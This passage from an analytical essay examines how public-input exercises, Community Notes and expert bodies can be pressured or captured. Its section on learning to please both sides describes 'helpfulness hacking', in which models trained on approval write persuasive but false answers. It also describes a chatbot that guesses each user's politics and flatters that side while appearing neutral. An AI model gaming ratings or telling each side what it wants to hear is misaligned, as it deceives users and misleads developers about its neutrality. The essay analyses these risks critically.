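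Sponsors of public-input exercises have similar power because they can decline to use the results. OpenAI declined to use a result when participants wanted to allow more tailored political content.

### Learning to please both sides

Training a model on approval can distort its answers even if every rater is honest and the owner means well. Li and colleagues call the risk of persuasive but wrong notes "helpfulness hacking". They expect it to grow as models improve, because a capable model could assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim. Raters would then have to find the flaw in a well-sourced argument for a false claim, which is much harder than spotting a careless note.

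A chatbot could also please both sides by telling them different things. In the PARETO study, each side preferred an argument for its own position to the balanced answer. A model that guessed each user's politics and took that user's side could therefore score higher than the balanced answer with both groups, and almost equally (0.74 and 0.75). Stray and colleagues' definition excludes this because both sides must rate the same answer. But a developer who relied on users' ratings of their own conversations might mistake a model that flatters each side for a neutral one.

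### Pressure on expert bodies

Governments, funders and lobbyists pressure expert bodies too. A government can cut an agency's budget or replace its head, and a company can pay for research on its own products, as with some of the cancer drug reports Goldman cites.

This kind of influence usually requires money or public office, so fewer people can attempt it than can buy ten phone numbers. But it can do more damage, because crowds rely on the same institutions. R Street found that notes disputing factual claims cited US statistical agencies more than 3,500 times. If an administration falsified an employment figure, notes could repeat it and still be approved by people in both parties.

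An accusation of capture can also discredit an institution that is doing its job. The post Musk quoted dismissed the Kyiv pollster as too close to Ukraine's government and dependent on American aid money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025). A pollster's funding is a fair reason to check its results against other polls, which in this case supported the same conclusion.

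Institutions can resist publicly in some ways. An agency head can resign and explain why, and NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission over alleged retaliation. A volunteer whose notes stop appearing may never learn whether honest opponents, a Telegram group or a rule change was responsible. Researchers can investigate using X's open data, but they can't easily examine a minister's private instructions to an agency. A chatbot trained on ratings that its developer kept secret would have neither an institution that could object publicly nor open data for researchers to examine.
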